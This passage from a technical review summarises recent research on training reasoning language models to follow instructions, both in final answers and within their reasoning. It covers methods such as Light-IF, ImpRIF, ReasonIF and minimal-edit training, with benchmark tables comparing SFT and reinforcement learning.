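RAIF's results do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the method includes an SFT loss and trains on maths problems as well as constraints. With chain of thought and no training, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 68.3. Reinforcement learning on the maths problems alone raised this to 72.1, whereas the full method without maths lowered it to 64.8. Fu and colleagues found that training on problems from the same maths collection reduced compliance, but they measured compliance on maths problems, while Qin and colleagues used mostly general requests. Even on these, maths training only brought the model back to about the level it reached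 when answering directly.

### Previewing and checking

Models built to reason can also reason superficially. In *Light-IF* (AAAI 2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues give the example of a ten-sentence article about city sounds at night, in which the third word of the fourth sentence had to be "light" or "lights". Qwen3-32B's reasoning listed the requirements and included a plan for a final check, but never tested a sentence. Their trained model drafted "under the neon lights", counted the words, found "neon" in third place and rewrote the sentence to begin "Under neon lights".

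They taught this behaviour in stages:

1. They generated 50,000 prompts with hard constraints and kept about 20,000 that a model could satisfy at least once in ten attempts.
2. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with reinforcement learning that favoured long, correct responses. Previewing and self-checking emerged.
3. They filtered responses from this model, and in one version from DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao as well, down to 2,000 good examples.
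4. They used these examples for SFT on the original model.
5. They applied GRPO to easy prompts and then to hard ones, with partial credit for each constraint.

Both SFT and ordinary GRPO tend to make a model too certain of its next token, so it explores fewer ways of reasoning. Wang and colleagues therefore excluded some tokens from the SFT loss, including those the model was still uncertain about, and added a term to GRPO that keeps entropy up.

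Light-IF raised Qwen3-32B's strict instruction-level accuracy on IFEval from 83.4% to 91.7% and its IFBench score from 36.4% to 56.5%. The smaller gain on CFBench, from 74% to 77%, suggests the method helps less with soft constraints. The GRPO stage used only Chinese prompts, but the model improved on the English tests.

In *ImpRIF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to work out constraints that the request leaves implicit. For instance, the shop might set the word limit at ten times the number of days the parcel is late. Each instruction comes with a graph of the steps needed to work out its constraints. The SFT responses follow the graph, and GRPO rewards both compliance and the quality of the reasoning.

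Both papers report results for SFT and reinforcement learning separately. The table shows instruction-level accuracy, except for ComplexBench, which uses its own score. The Light-IF results cover only the easier of its two GRPO stages.

| Method | Model | Test | None added | SFT only | RL only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-IF | Qwen3-1.7B | IFEval | 69.7 | 78.4 | 80.4 | 84.5 |
| Light-IF | Qwen3-1.7B | IFBench | 27.5 | 32.8 | 32.7 | 34.4 |
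| ImpRIF | Qwen3-4B | SysBench | 60.2 | 67.1 | 61.2 | 70.7 |
| ImpRIF | Qwen3-8B | SysBench | 66.5 | 75.6 | 71.5 | 79.1 |
| ImpRIF | Qwen3-32B | SysBench | 73.7 | 83.6 | 78.8 | 86.0 |
| ImpRIF | Qwen3-32B | ComplexBench | 82.0 | 84.1 | 83.4 | 85.2 |

Combining SFT and reinforcement learning gave the best result in every row. In ImpRIF, SFT contributed more than reinforcement learning, perhaps because its traces show a structure that the model would rarely find by trial and error. On FollowBench, adding reinforcement learning after SFT changed the scores by less than a point. In Light-IF, SFT alone and reinforcement learning alone contributed about equally, but some of the SFT examples came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so the SFT column includes some of the effect of that training.

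In Light-IF, the gain from combining the two stages also depended on the measures to preserve entropy. Ordinary SFT followed by ordinary GRPO scored 76.2% on IFEval, lower than either of the single stages in the table.

### Reusing data made for other models

Most of the constraint datasets described earlier pair an instruction with a finished response, without any reasoning. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on such data can quickly stop a reasoning model from producing complete reasoning, even when it stays accurate on the task. Datasets like Crab or AutoIF may therefore not work unchanged for a developer who wants to keep the reasoning.

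Reinforcement learning is easier to apply to reasoning models because the model generates its own reasoning during training. In *Olmo 3* (2025), a longer run of reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model added 4 points on IFEval and 20 on IFBench. The run also trained the model on tasks other than following constraints, so the constraint training may not account for the whole gain.

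There is little evidence on DPO for compliance in reasoning models, and Mistral's results leave its effect unknown.

### Constraints on the reasoning itself

Some users need the reasoning to follow instructions too, for example so that they can read it in their own language or limit its cost. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests such compliance on 300 maths, science and common-sense questions. Each question comes with one of six instructions about the reasoning, such as using only capital letters, avoiding commas or staying within a word limit.

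Six open models followed instructions in their reasoning 15.6% of the time on average, compared with 57.3% when the same instructions applied to the visible response. The best, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, scored just under 25% in its reasoning and 78.7% in its response. None of the six reasoned in capital letters or in JSON when instructed to.

Kwon and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on its own reasoning, rewritten to comply. With 238 examples, compliance rose from 11% to 27%, while accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73%. After another 715 examples, compliance reached 44% but accuracy fell to 68%.

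Training a model to follow instructions in its reasoning can also make its final answer follow instructions less well. In *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on instructions about reasoning. In the version whose reasoning complied best, constraint-level accuracy on IFEval rose from 39.3% to 76.3% in the reasoning but fell from 87.0% to 47.5% in the final answer. They then trained two small sets of added weights and swapped them when the reasoning ended, which kept accuracy at 76.3% in the reasoning and restored it to 86.2% in the answer.

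Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, made much larger gains on ReasonIF by changing which tokens count in the loss. An editor, part program and part GPT-5, finds the first place where the reasoning breaks the instruction and replaces as little as possible, usually one or two tokens. The model continues from there until the next mistake. Training then raises the probability of only the replacements:

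L = −log p(correction | everything before it; θ)

If the reasoning must avoid commas and the model writes "Dear Ms Okafor,", the only training target is the token that replaces the comma. Another loss term keeps the model close to the original elsewhere.

The table shows results for Qwen3-32B, averaged over three training runs. The new instructions have structures absent from the training data, such as comparing two approaches before choosing one. The last column gives accuracy on olympiad problems without any instruction about the reasoning.

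| Training | ReasonIF | New instructions | Olympiad maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 13 | 2 | 61 |
| SFT on the model's own edited reasoning | 40 | 5 | 61 |
| SFT on GPT-5's responses | 92 | 63 | 43 |
| GRPO | 64 | 30 | 60 |
| Edits only, fixed dataset | 87 | 68 | 57 |
| Edits only, renewed during training | 97 | 34 | 59 |

SFT on edited reasoning and the fixed version of edit training used the same text, so the gap between their scores, 40% and 87%, comes from the training objective. Imitating GPT-5 also led to good compliance, but lowered the score on the maths problems by 18 points. Renewing the edits gave the best score on familiar instructions but a much lower one on new ones, probably because later edits concentrated on the remaining mistakes in the six trained types.

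### Correcting a draft

Yakovleva and colleagues also used edit training to improve the final answer. They taught Qwen3-32B to write a draft in its reasoning, review it against the prompt's constraint and revise it if necessary. Each training prompt had one constraint, drawn from one of three IFEval types.

When the prompt asked for this procedure, accuracy rose from 85% to 96% on prompts with a single constraint of a trained type. With several constraints per prompt, it rose from 81% to 85% on the trained types and fell by about two points on other types, a drop small enough to be chance.

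The model was poor at finding its own mistakes. Of 631 drafts that broke a constraint, it flagged and revised 18%, and 62% of those revisions succeeded, so it fixed about one faulty draft in nine. To enforce its ban on commas, the shop could use a program to find them and have the model rewrite the text.
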